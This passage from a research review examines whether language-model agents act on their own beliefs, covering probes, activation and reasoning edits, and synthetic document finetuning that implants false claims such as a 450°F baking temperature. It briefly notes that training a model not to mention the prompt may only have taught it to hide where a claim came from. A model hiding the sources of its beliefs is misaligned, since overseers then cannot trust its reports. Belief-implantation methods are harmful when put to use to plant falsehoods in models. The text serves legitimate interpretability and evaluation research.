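| Medium | 98.4% | 99.8% | 100% |

With medium reasoning, GPT-5.5 always acted correctly when it was given a probability without the data. Its small residual in separate conversations therefore probably came from using a different estimate for the decision. Without reasoning, telling the model the probability barely helped, which suggests that it often failed to work out which label had the lower expected loss.

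Sun and colleagues note that the model without reasoning may not have fully adopted the stated probability. This seems less likely in the version without the data, where the model had no evidence to base another estimate on. The stated probability was also the model's own estimate, so these tests show whether GPT-5.5 can act on a probability it is given, but not how it responds to one that contradicts its beliefs.

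### A coding task with 46 states

*Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) contains the clearest example of the reverse substitution in a language model. The model read a one-page description and estimated the probabilities of each move's outcomes in a simulated coding job with 46 possible states. A solver that chose moves using these estimates averaged 29.94 minutes per task, the same as when it used the true probabilities.

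The model's own quick judgements took 32.96 minutes, about 10% longer, and its choices after reasoning took 32.21 minutes. The quick judgements matched the solution based on the true probabilities in only 54% of states, and the choices after reasoning matched it in only 59%. The model's estimates may still have been inaccurate in ways that did not change which move was best.

The experiment has several limitations. Claude wrote the simulated world, including its probabilities, and Claude models also supplied the estimates, so those estimates may have been unusually good. The quick judgements came from Claude Opus 5.5 and the reasoned choices from the older Claude Opus 5, so the gap after reasoning may be too large. Vatsa and Eiers designed the list of states to contain what the solver needed, which is harder to do for a real job.

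The solver's 29.94 minutes was not the best possible result either. Some facts about the job were hidden, and the solver did not track how likely they were. A method that tracked these probabilities took 27.9 minutes.

This experiment fills three cells of the two-by-two design, both of the solver's and the one for the unaltered model. It omits the true-model substitution, in which the model reads the true probabilities and then makes its own choices. Without that cell, the extra two or three minutes could come from poor planning, a mismatch between stated and used beliefs, or a preference for safer moves. Comparing how much the completion times varied would help test the last explanation, because a model that gives up speed for safety should have fewer very slow tasks.

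In their study of failed software tests at Mozilla, Vatsa and Eiers gave models the prices and estimated probabilities that their solver used. The open model Qwen3.8-27B chose to rerun the test first in 612 of 631 failures, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 541. These choices could reflect either caution or a fixed habit of rerunning tests. Raising the price of a rerun would help to separate the two, because a model following a habit would keep choosing reruns. On the 169 failures with complete records, Qwen's choices cost $13.23 per failure, the same as a simple rule of rerunning once and then asking a developer. The solver's choices cost $14.16, so these records give no sign that Qwen lost money by departing from the solver's choices. In simulations that filled in the missing records, the solver was clearly cheaper, but Vatsa and Eiers warn that such simulations can favour it.

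Better probabilities would have done little to correct Qwen's main failure in the customer-support experiment. Qwen solved only 31 of 114 phone problems, mostly because it passed customers to a human while there were still checks to try. It solved 102 when a controller made it complete the checks, and 97 when the controller put them in random order, ignoring how common each fault was. Qwen solved 62 when it reasoned first, and 103 when it also had a checklist. The improvement with reasoning and a checklist suggests that Qwen handed customers off early mostly because it lost track of what remained to be done, rather than because it disliked risk.

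### When mentioning a probability changes the choice

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling a model the true probability changes its preferences. They described patients to four models and asked for the probability of a condition such as diabetes or heart disease. Separately, they asked each model to decide whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

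They then looked for the costs that best explained each model's decisions. If $p$ is the reported probability, diagnosing has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$, ruling out costs $p\,c_{FN}$, and deferring costs a fixed $c_{\text{defer}}$. Writing $\bar{\ell}(a)$ for the expected cost of action $a$, they assumed that

$$\Pr(a) = \frac{e^{-\bar{\ell}(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\bar{\ell}(a')}},$$

so a model can make mistakes but makes costly ones less often. Only the ratios between the three costs have a meaning, because the overall scale also depends on how random the choices are.

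The fitted costs changed substantially when the prompt stated the true probability, which suggests that stating it did more than correct the models' beliefs. In some settings the models had deferred almost every time, as though deferring had almost no cost, but they deferred less often once the prompt contained a probability. Yamin and colleagues also predicted how much each model would gain if its beliefs became correct and its costs stayed fixed. These predictions had a weak negative correlation with the actual gains (−0.26). Allowing the costs to change as well raised the correlation to 0.75, though this is partly built in, because the method estimated the new costs from the same decisions it was predicting.

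The model's fitted costs also changed substantially when the researchers put its own earlier estimate in the prompt, which helps to explain the change seen with the true probabilities. This condition is the language-model version of running the old environment model through the new connection, and the check fails here because stating the old belief in the prompt already changes the behaviour. To measure the effect of correct beliefs, an experimenter should therefore compare a prompt stating the true probability with one stating the model's own estimate, not with one stating no probability.

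The next table shows how often each model's decision was the best one under the costs fitted to its behaviour in that condition.

| Model | No probability stated | Own estimate stated | True probability stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |

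Most of the improvement appeared when the prompt repeated the model's own estimate. Correcting that estimate improved results slightly more for three of the models, but not for GPT-5 with high reasoning. The percentages measure how consistently a model follows its own fitted costs, so a model can score high even if its costs differ from the user's.

### Models that only partly adopt a user's costs

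Yamin and colleagues also told the models which costs to use. The fitted costs usually moved towards the stated ones, but often fell short or overshot. Those for GPT-5 with high reasoning were the most likely to end up near the stated costs, though their ratios still moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's cost ratios moved the wrong way in 25% of settings and were the most likely of any model's to fall short.

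Sun and colleagues describe this result as models reverting to their own preferences. That fits the cases in which a model stopped short of the user's costs, but not those in which it overshot them, which were most common in Llama 4 Scout. Keeping its own costs also would not make a model move in the wrong direction. Some of these errors look more like trouble using the numbers.

The costs that models reported predicted between 24% and 60% of their decisions, depending on the model and how the researchers asked. The fitted costs predicted more decisions for every model, so asking a model about its costs would not have revealed the problem. A model that still deviates after reading the true probabilities and the user's costs may therefore be acting on different costs, even if it can repeat the user's.

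### Supplied beliefs in longer tasks

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, built a program that tracks what an agent should believe when it must act repeatedly without seeing everything that matters. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the agent might need an egg that could be in any of several containers. It can ask the program where the egg is and receive a list of possible locations with their probabilities. Each time the agent searches a container without finding the egg, the program removes that container from the list and raises the other probabilities.

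The answers contain the correct probabilities given what the agent has seen. They do not reveal where the egg is, whereas a copied simulator can.

Kumar and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three text games. They added a second tool, a move checker that rejects impossible moves. With both tools, every model earned more reward or earned it in fewer steps. Sonnet could already complete most tasks in two of the games, so it gained little there. It gained much more in BabyAI, a game about finding objects on a grid, where the move checker alone made little difference.

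The program also records what the agent has already seen, which might have explained the gains. A version that kept this record but gave no information about unseen objects helped Llama and Qwen in some cases, but the version with beliefs consistently did better.

In another test, the researchers made some hiding places much more likely than others, with the $k$-th most likely place $k^{1.25}$ times less likely than the first. With ten possible places, the first has a 42% chance, and an agent that searches in order of probability will look in 2.9 places on average, compared with 5.5 for one that searches at random. The researchers compared full answers with ones that listed the possible places without probabilities. Agents solved about as many tasks either way within the limit of 30 actions, but they solved them sooner with the probabilities, so they evidently used the numbers to decide where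 to look first.

The gains could reflect the unaided agents' lack of information rather than bad reasoning. In one task, Sonnet ran out of actions looking for an egg that was in the garbage can. It had searched the fridge and other plausible places, including some where the game never puts eggs. The program had the game's rules for placing objects. Sonnet did not, and its beliefs about where to find eggs were reasonable for an ordinary kitchen but wrong for this one.

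### Agents that do not use the simulator

An agent may not benefit from a tool it is given. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models try actions in an exact copy of their environment before acting for real. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake, moving through a house, handling objects with a robot arm and pushing boxes in Sokoban. The table shows how often some of the models used the copy at least once, and their average success with and without access to it.

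| Model | Tasks in which it used the copy | Success without access | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | nearly 100% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

Six of the nine models did worse with access, one did the same, and only the two GPT-5 models improved. On the frozen lake, access raised GPT-5's success rate from 77% to 89%. Newer models may use such a tool better.

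Infrequent use of the copy cannot fully explain the results, because Llama 4 Maverick consulted it in almost every task and still lost eight percentage points. Requiring the models to simulate each action before taking it made their results even worse. Qian and colleagues found that agents often repeated the same actions or kept revising their plans without making progress. Agents also tended to do worse on tasks where they ran more simulations, though this may be partly because they simulate more when they are already stuck.

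When an experimenter puts the simulator inside MuZero's search, the search has to use it, but a language-model agent given the simulator can ignore or misread its predictions. Any deviation that remains is therefore weak evidence about the agent's objective or risk attitude unless the experimenter also checks what the agent simulated and whether its next action took the result into account.

The belief program of Kumar and colleagues was also optional, but it helped, possibly because its answers were easier to use. An agent can choose its next action directly from a ranked list of places. A simulation shows the result of one action, so the agent still has to compare it with the alternatives.

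### Risk attitude or poor optimisation?

In the labelling task of Sun and colleagues, the positive label becomes less favourable as the threshold rises, and the negative label becomes more favourable. An agent with a fixed belief and a stable risk attitude should therefore switch from positive to negative at most once, however much it likes or dislikes risk. GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning always met this condition. Without reasoning, it failed in 10% to 18% of cases, depending on the number of features. Qwen 3.6 without reasoning failed in 29% of cases with no features and in more than half of cases with five. A fixed risk attitude cannot explain these failures, although the models might also have one.

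*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) found a similar divide in the risky choices of 20 models. Reasoning models came close to maximising the average payoff. Their choices changed little whether the prompt stated the probabilities or listed past outcomes, and whether it described the options as gains or losses. Conversational models were less rational, and their choices depended on the order of the options and on the wording. They also chose very differently when given probabilities than when given past outcomes, a difference known as the description–experience gap. A conversational model could therefore look cautious in one test but not in a reworded version of it. After comparing related open models, Ge and colleagues suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference between the two groups, which again suggests that they differ in skill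 at working out the best choice.

The strongest sign of caution in these studies is that the models Yamin and colleagues tested often deferred, which avoids the chance of a wrong diagnosis. But the fitted penalties cannot show whether a model dislikes risk or assigns only a small penalty to deferral. The models also became more decisive after reading their own estimates, so at least some of their caution depended on how the prompt presented the uncertainty.

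Changing the stated costs could separate these explanations. Suppose the prompt gives the true probability and sets the cost of deferring at 1 and of either error at 4. A risk-neutral model should defer when its chance of being wrong is above 25%. If an error costs 2 instead, the cut-off should be 50%. A risk-averse model that responds to the square of each cost would have cut-offs of about 6% and 25% in these two cases. A model that ignores the user's costs and applies its own would have the same cut-off in both. If the cut-off changes with the prompt's wording, the model has no stable risk attitude to measure.

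The risk-averse models that Dhoot and colleagues trained could serve as a control for this kind of test. The test should detect risk aversion in those models and much less in the same models before training.

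## Can a language model's own beliefs be read or changed?

Researchers can recover useful information about a language model's beliefs, and they can sometimes change those beliefs. But they have not shown that the beliefs they recover are the ones that cause the model's actions, or that changing them leaves the model's objective and risk attitude unchanged. An experimenter can ask the model what it believes, decode the belief from the network's internal activity, or alter the belief and see what the model does.

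### A supply manager that explains its orders

In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) put four language models in charge of restocking an electronics importer for 26 simulated weeks. Demand, a supplier, freight prices, the port, product quality and the Suez Canal can each go through a bad spell, which the model can detect only from symptoms such as how long ships wait for a berth. Sea freight costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, air freight costs $15, and every unit of unmet demand costs $20. The model must give its reasons with each weekly order, so every run produces 26 statements of what it believed.

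Two computer policies play the same 50 scenarios, with identical shocks and noise. The simpler one ignores the symptoms and always orders enough to bring its stock, including goods in transit, up to about 93 units. The other is Bayesian. Each week it updates its probability $b_t(x)$ that a factor such as the port is in condition $x$:

$$b_t(x) \propto Q(y_t \mid x) \sum_{x'} P(x \mid x')\, b_{t-1}(x').$$

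The transition probabilities $P$ predict how the port has changed since last week, and $Q$ gives the chance of this week's reading $y_t$ in each condition. The policy then simulates about 200 possible futures, tries a short list of orders in each, and picks the cheapest. If $C$ is the model's total cost, its skill score is

$$\frac{C_{\text{simple}} - C}{C_{\text{simple}} - C_{\text{Bayes}}},$$

which is 0 for a model that does as well as the simple rule and 1 for one that does as well as the Bayesian policy.

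| Model | Bad spells it named | Average delay in weeks | Average skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 |

All four models detected most of the problems quickly, but two of them did worse than a rule that doesn't detect problems at all. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the failures came mainly from how the models chose orders, not from their estimates of the hidden conditions.

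This conclusion is too strong. The Bayesian policy never sees the hidden conditions, but it uses the simulation's exact transition probabilities, while the models receive only a description in words. Deb and Krishnan disclose this difference, which matters because a model can identify a problem and still misjudge how long it will last. A congested port has an 85% chance of staying congested for another week, up to a limit of eight weeks. Early in a spell, the chance of at least three more weeks is $0.85^3$, or about 61%. A model that put the weekly chance at 50% would calculate 12.5% instead. It would identify the congestion just as promptly, but it would reasonably expect its delayed goods to arrive soon.

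Claude Sonnet 5 did something like this in one scenario. Its stock had run out, and it had correctly identified the congestion, but it ordered nothing because 104 units were already in transit. Those units were stuck behind the blocked port. The model may have planned badly, or it may have been wrong about how long the delay would last.

The detection rate also ignores false alarms. A model that named all six problems every week would score 100% with no delay. The two models with the lowest skill were the quickest to name problems, and they seem from their records to have spent too much on protection. They may have overreacted to real problems or believed in problems that did not exist.

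Some apparent failures to act may be sensible. Deb and Krishnan fault GPT-5.4 for never inspecting a shipment in 63% of the scenarios with quality problems. An inspection costs $40, and each defective unit costs $15 to rework. With 6% of units defective, an inspection saves enough on rework to cover its cost only if the shipment has more than 44 units, about two weeks' demand. However, an inspection can also prevent missed sales.

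An experimenter could hold the models' beliefs fixed by adding the transition probabilities and the Bayesian policy's weekly estimates to the prompts. If a model accepted these figures and still did worse than the simple rule, mistaken beliefs could not be the reason.

### Bets against the model's own forecast

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) compared the beliefs that language models report with the bets they make. They asked seven models for the probabilities of future events listed on the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed them the market's probabilities and told them to bet in line with their beliefs. A model that gives an event a 70% chance when the market gives it 50% should bet that it will happen. No model bet in line with its own forecasts more than 79% of the time, and the GPT-4o models usually bet against theirs.

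A partial shift towards the market's figure would not explain these results, although seeing that figure could have changed the models' estimates. A model whose estimate fell from 70% to 60% should bet less, but on the same side. Most of the models could also bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin, and each model tended to bet the same way when the researchers changed the utility function it was supposed to maximise. The bets therefore seem to depend on something fairly stable other than the reported probability.

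Pal and colleagues also estimated confidence from the scores a model gives possible answers, and from how often it repeats an answer when sampled repeatedly on the same question. Stated probabilities were much better calibrated than answer scores (an average error of 0.127 against 0.428) but matched the models' behaviour less well. Repeated sampling did best on both measures, so it may be the better choice for an experimenter who can only ask questions.

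*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar failure in question answering. Models keep answering even when wrong answers carry a high penalty, and they lose far more than they would if they abstained whenever their stated confidence was too low. This comparison, a form of reverse substitution, suggests that the models' stated confidence contains useful information that their decisions do not reflect.

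### Decoding beliefs in the grid world

A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict a fact from a network's activations, the numbers its layers produce as it processes text. Okcu and colleagues trained probes on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, using 3,194 decisions in the grid with the key and the locked door. The probes predicted the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Combining these predictions gives a probability $q(s)$ for every state $s$ at two points, before the model reasons and just before it acts.

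With $g$ for the value function inferred from the model's choices, and $T(s,a)$ for the state that action $a$ leads to from state $s$, the belief–action gap is

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[g(T(s,a'))\right] - \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[g(T(s,a))\right],$$

and the value of knowing the state is

$$I = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\max_{a'} g(T(s,a'))\right] - \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[g(T(s,a'))\right].$$

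Suppose the agent thinks two states are equally likely. Going right is worth 10 in the first and 0 in the second, while going up is worth 0 in the first and 6 in the second. If the agent goes up, it gets 3 on average, which is 2 less than the 5 it would get by going right. An agent that knew the state would average 8, so knowing the state is worth another 3. The agent's full regret is therefore 5.

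The average gap fell from 0.467 when the model moved without reasoning to 0.268 when it reasoned first. The value of knowing the state rose from 0.214 to 0.314. Reasoning therefore seems to have made the model's actions more consistent with its beliefs, even though those beliefs became less certain.

The prompt showed the whole grid, including the agent's position, so the apparent loss of certainty may come from the probes rather than the model. The probes identified the agent's exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and only 13.1% afterwards, perhaps because the later activations mostly concern the coming move.

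The fitted values are a bigger weakness. At best, they predicted 45.2% of the model's actions in states left out of the fitting, where a random guess among four moves would be right 25% of the time. In a separate experiment with a different grid, the researchers fitted the same kind of value function to optimal actions instead of the model's own, and accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. The activations apparently contained enough information to rank the moves well, but the model's own choices did not follow any ranking that the method could find. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from errors in the fitted values rather than from the model's failure to act on its beliefs. The values before and after reasoning were also fitted separately, so the two gaps may not be on quite the same scale.

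In three decisions, the model moved into a wall, but when asked separately about the same grid, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. These cases are more direct evidence of a mismatch, though they are too few to show how common it is.

### Better play from decoded beliefs

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) used probes to try to decode facts that were hidden from three open models. The models played a form of poker, a party game with a secret word, and a repeated game in which each player chooses between two actions. In the repeated game, the opponent chose each action with a fixed probability that the model had to infer. In four of five comparisons, the probes recovered the hidden facts more accurately than the models reported them.

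In a reverse substitution, the researchers then calculated which action had the highest average payoff in each repeated game under the decoded belief about the opponent. That action would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. For Llama 3.1 70B, it would have achieved 96.2% of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the opponent's strategy.

The probe may have inferred some of these beliefs itself rather than reading them from the model. As a control, Sobotka and colleagues trained a similar predictor on the raw record of the game instead of the model's activations. It stayed near chance on two harder questions but came close to the probe's accuracy on the opponent's strategy, which is little more than a count of past moves. The model had access to those moves but may not have formed a belief about the strategy. The main finding does not depend on the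 probe, because the models would also have done better than they did by acting on their stated beliefs.

Part of the loss came from a bias towards the label A. The models often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, but much less when it was labelled B. The researchers swapped the labels and confirmed that the letter mattered, not the order of the options. An experimenter who always labelled the sure payment A and the gamble B could easily mistake this bias for risk aversion.

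The prompt told the models to answer with only a letter, which may have made their play worse. Among newer models, GPT-5.4 mini mostly closed the gap when it had two actions to choose from, but the gap returned when it had three.

### Editing the activations or the reasoning

Even an accurate probe cannot show that a belief causes an action. Sobotka and colleagues tested for causation by shifting the model's activations in the direction their probes had found, for example towards the belief that an opponent held a stronger card. They then compared the model's play with how it played when the opponent really did hold a stronger card. In the repeated game, the shift moved the model's play closer to how it played under the real condition in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. For gpt-oss-20b in poker, the shift did no better than chance.

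Okcu and colleagues changed the model's actions much more by editing its written reasoning. They took the first part of its reasoning about one decision and attached it to the prompt for another. On average, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action from the attached reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the action it had originally chosen. Adding one sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct switched its preferred action in 62.5% of cases even when it had given its eventual choice a probability of at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred action in under 10% of cases overall.

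Their edits to the activations had far less effect. Adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action 3.6% of the time, the same rate as adding a random direction of equal size. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens (words or parts of words) with those from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases. Editing other layers, or editing them differently, might work better.

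These edits did not isolate the model's beliefs. The added sentence was an instruction rather than a factual claim, and the activation edits also targeted the choice of action. Transplanted reasoning may mislead the model about the grid, but it may also contain the start of a plan. To change only a belief, an experimenter could insert a false statement about the grid, such as that the door is already open. If the model believed this statement, it should stop looking for the key and head for the door.

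### Training a belief into the model

Synthetic document finetuning changes a model's beliefs through further training. Researchers use a language model to write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other texts that treat some claim as true, then train the target model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used 40,000 documents per claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They used one set to teach Llama 3.3 70B that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F.

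The researchers judged how deeply a model held a belief by whether it used the claim in related tasks, kept it under challenge, and had activations resembling those for true statements. They also tried stating each claim in a persuasive prompt. Prompted models used the claims in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, but often abandoned them when another model argued against them. Models trained on documents usually kept the claims, even when a prompt told them their recent training had included something false. Longer reasoning also made little difference to the trained models' beliefs, which matters for agents that reason before acting.

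Training implanted implausible claims less deeply. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to find errors in a text. Ordinary probes classified most implanted claims as true, whether they came from documents or from a prompt. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes on a smaller model to look for a consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and truths. These identified most of the false claims, but not the most plausible ones, such as invented versions of recent events. The stricter probes may have detected a quirk of the documents, so their results do not prove that the model disbelieved the claims.

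This method needs a new training run for each set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, instead tried to train a single model to believe any claim placed inside a special tag in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many different claims, each document preceded by its claim in the tag. Before this training, when the model went along with a tagged claim, it almost always mentioned that the claim came from the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger measured how often the model used an unfamiliar claim without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions, this rate rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000.

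Sutradhar and Roger also looked for hidden disbelief by translating the model's activations into words. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared much more often when the original model considered a false claim than when it had none to consider. In the trained model, false claims in the tag produced no more of these words than true ones. But the trained model was easier to talk out of a claim than a model trained on that claim alone. Rewarding it for not mentioning the prompt improved some scores, but may only have taught it to hide where the claim came from.

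### What would count as a true-model substitution?

Asking a language model for its beliefs or decoding them does not change them, so these methods can support only the reverse substitution, in which an exact solver is given the model's beliefs. The solver would need every belief that affects the choice, including beliefs about how the world changes from week to week. The experimenter would also need evidence that the model acts on the recovered beliefs. One test is to vary the information the model gets about a gamble, recording the recovered probability and the model's decision each time. If the model uses that probability and has a stable risk attitude, it should always switch between rejecting and accepting at about the same value. If the switching point varies, either the experimenter has recovered the wrong belief or the model has no stable threshold.

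To count as changing a model's belief, an activation edit would have to make the model act as it does when the new belief is actually true, the standard that Sobotka and colleagues applied. The experimenter would also have to show that the edit did not change the model's goals, for example by checking that the model makes the same choices between guaranteed outcomes as before.

Training on documents comes closest to substituting the true environment model, because the implanted belief can persist when the language model reasons about it or is challenged on it. But both sets of experiments implanted factual claims. They did not test whether a model would use an implanted probability correctly in a gamble, or whether the training changed its attitude to risk.

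Suppose a model estimates that a gamble has a 45% chance of success when the true chance is 55%. An experimenter could train one copy of the model on documents that give the true figure, and a second copy on the same documents with 45% in its place. The second copy is a control, like a prompt that repeats the model's own estimate. If it behaves differently from the original model, the training has changed something besides the belief. The documents should not describe anyone taking or refusing the gamble, because the model could learn that person's attitude to risk along with the number. The two copies should also make the same choices about gambles that the documents never mention.

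With the tag, this test would require less training, because the experimenter could give one trained model many different probabilities and find its decision threshold. The tag also seems to do less damage, since models trained on a single claim became worse at telling real things from invented ones, while those trained with the tag kept most of that ability. Sutradhar and Roger expect falsehoods to be harder to instill in more capable models, but a true probability should be easier to instill because it conflicts with less of what the model has already learned.
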